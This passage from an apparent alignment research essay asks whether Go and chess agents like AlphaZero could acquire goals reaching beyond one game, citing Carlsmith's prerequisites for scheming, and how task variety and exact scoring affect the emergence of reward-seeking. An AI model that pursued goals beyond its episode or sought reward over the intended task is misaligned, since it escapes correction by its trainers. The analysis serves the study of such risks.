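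*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* describes how this can happen in agents that plan. Such an agent usually judges a plan with a learned estimate of its value, since the actual reward arrives only after the agent has acted. Training makes the estimate agree with the reward in familiar situations, but the two may differ in new ones. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would strongly activate the brain's reward system, but the person's learned estimate of its value is low, so they don't take it and the reward never changes the estimate.

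In Go, the equivalent ambiguity is whether the program's goal covers one game or all future games. A program whose goal was to win the current game would play identically to one whose goal was to win as many games as possible, because losing one game could not help it win others. A reward of +1 for each win would be consistent with both goals. So even with an exact score and a closed environment, a program could have a goal that extends beyond the episode, which is one of Carlsmith's prerequisites for scheming.

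Carlsmith suggests removing far-reaching goals before a model understands its situation. Trainers can offer the model a trade of coins now for more coins later, and penalise it for accepting. Ordinary Go training never offers such a trade. The closed game keeps a far-reaching goal from doing harm, but it also keeps training from finding and correcting that goal.

It is doubtful that a Go network could have such a goal. Carlsmith observes that a model may measure time in units from its own environment, such as simulation steps, instead of days or years. AlphaZero received the number of moves played as an input, and that count restarted with each game, so a goal in those units would naturally end with the game. Carlsmith thinks, however, that confusion about time makes far-reaching goals more likely on the whole, because a model without a clear idea of an episode has no particular reason to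 stop caring when it ends. His argument seems more plausible for a system that goes on to act in the world than for one that only ever sees a board.

### Training on one fixed game

The number of different tasks may matter as much as how well each is scored. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. In the mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, which suggests that variety is one such pressure.

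By contrast, Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each fixed game, so the chess network never had to work out what would score in an unfamiliar task. Even if it had some general tendency to look for reward, that tendency would have competed with specialised skills that were getting all the practice.

In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more environments training needs before reward-seeking takes over. This relationship is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so if a tenfold drop in the starting rate required three times as many environments, a hundredfold drop would require about nine times as many. A policy with no concept of reward has a starting rate of zero. Logarithmic scales have no zero, so the line doesn't give a number of environments at which reward-seeking would take over.

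The simulations also assume that reward-seeking works better than ordinary skill, at least on average. It may not when scores are exact and environments are closed. A program trained on fifty well-scored board games would probably learn something general, but that could be looking several moves ahead, which works in all fifty and doesn't involve thinking about a grader. A commenter makes a similar point about arithmetic, which is useful almost everywhere and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Training on varied tasks favours whatever is useful across them, and the evaluators help to determine what that is.

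This complicates the table of known cases, because the language models in the bottom row knew about training, but many had also practised on far more varied tasks than any Go program had. To find out what the evaluator contributes, researchers will have to keep both the model and the range of tasks the same. One useful case would be a language model given long reinforcement learning on chess alone, able to choose only legal moves. Unlike AlphaZero, it would know what training is, but it would have the same narrow task and exact scoring.
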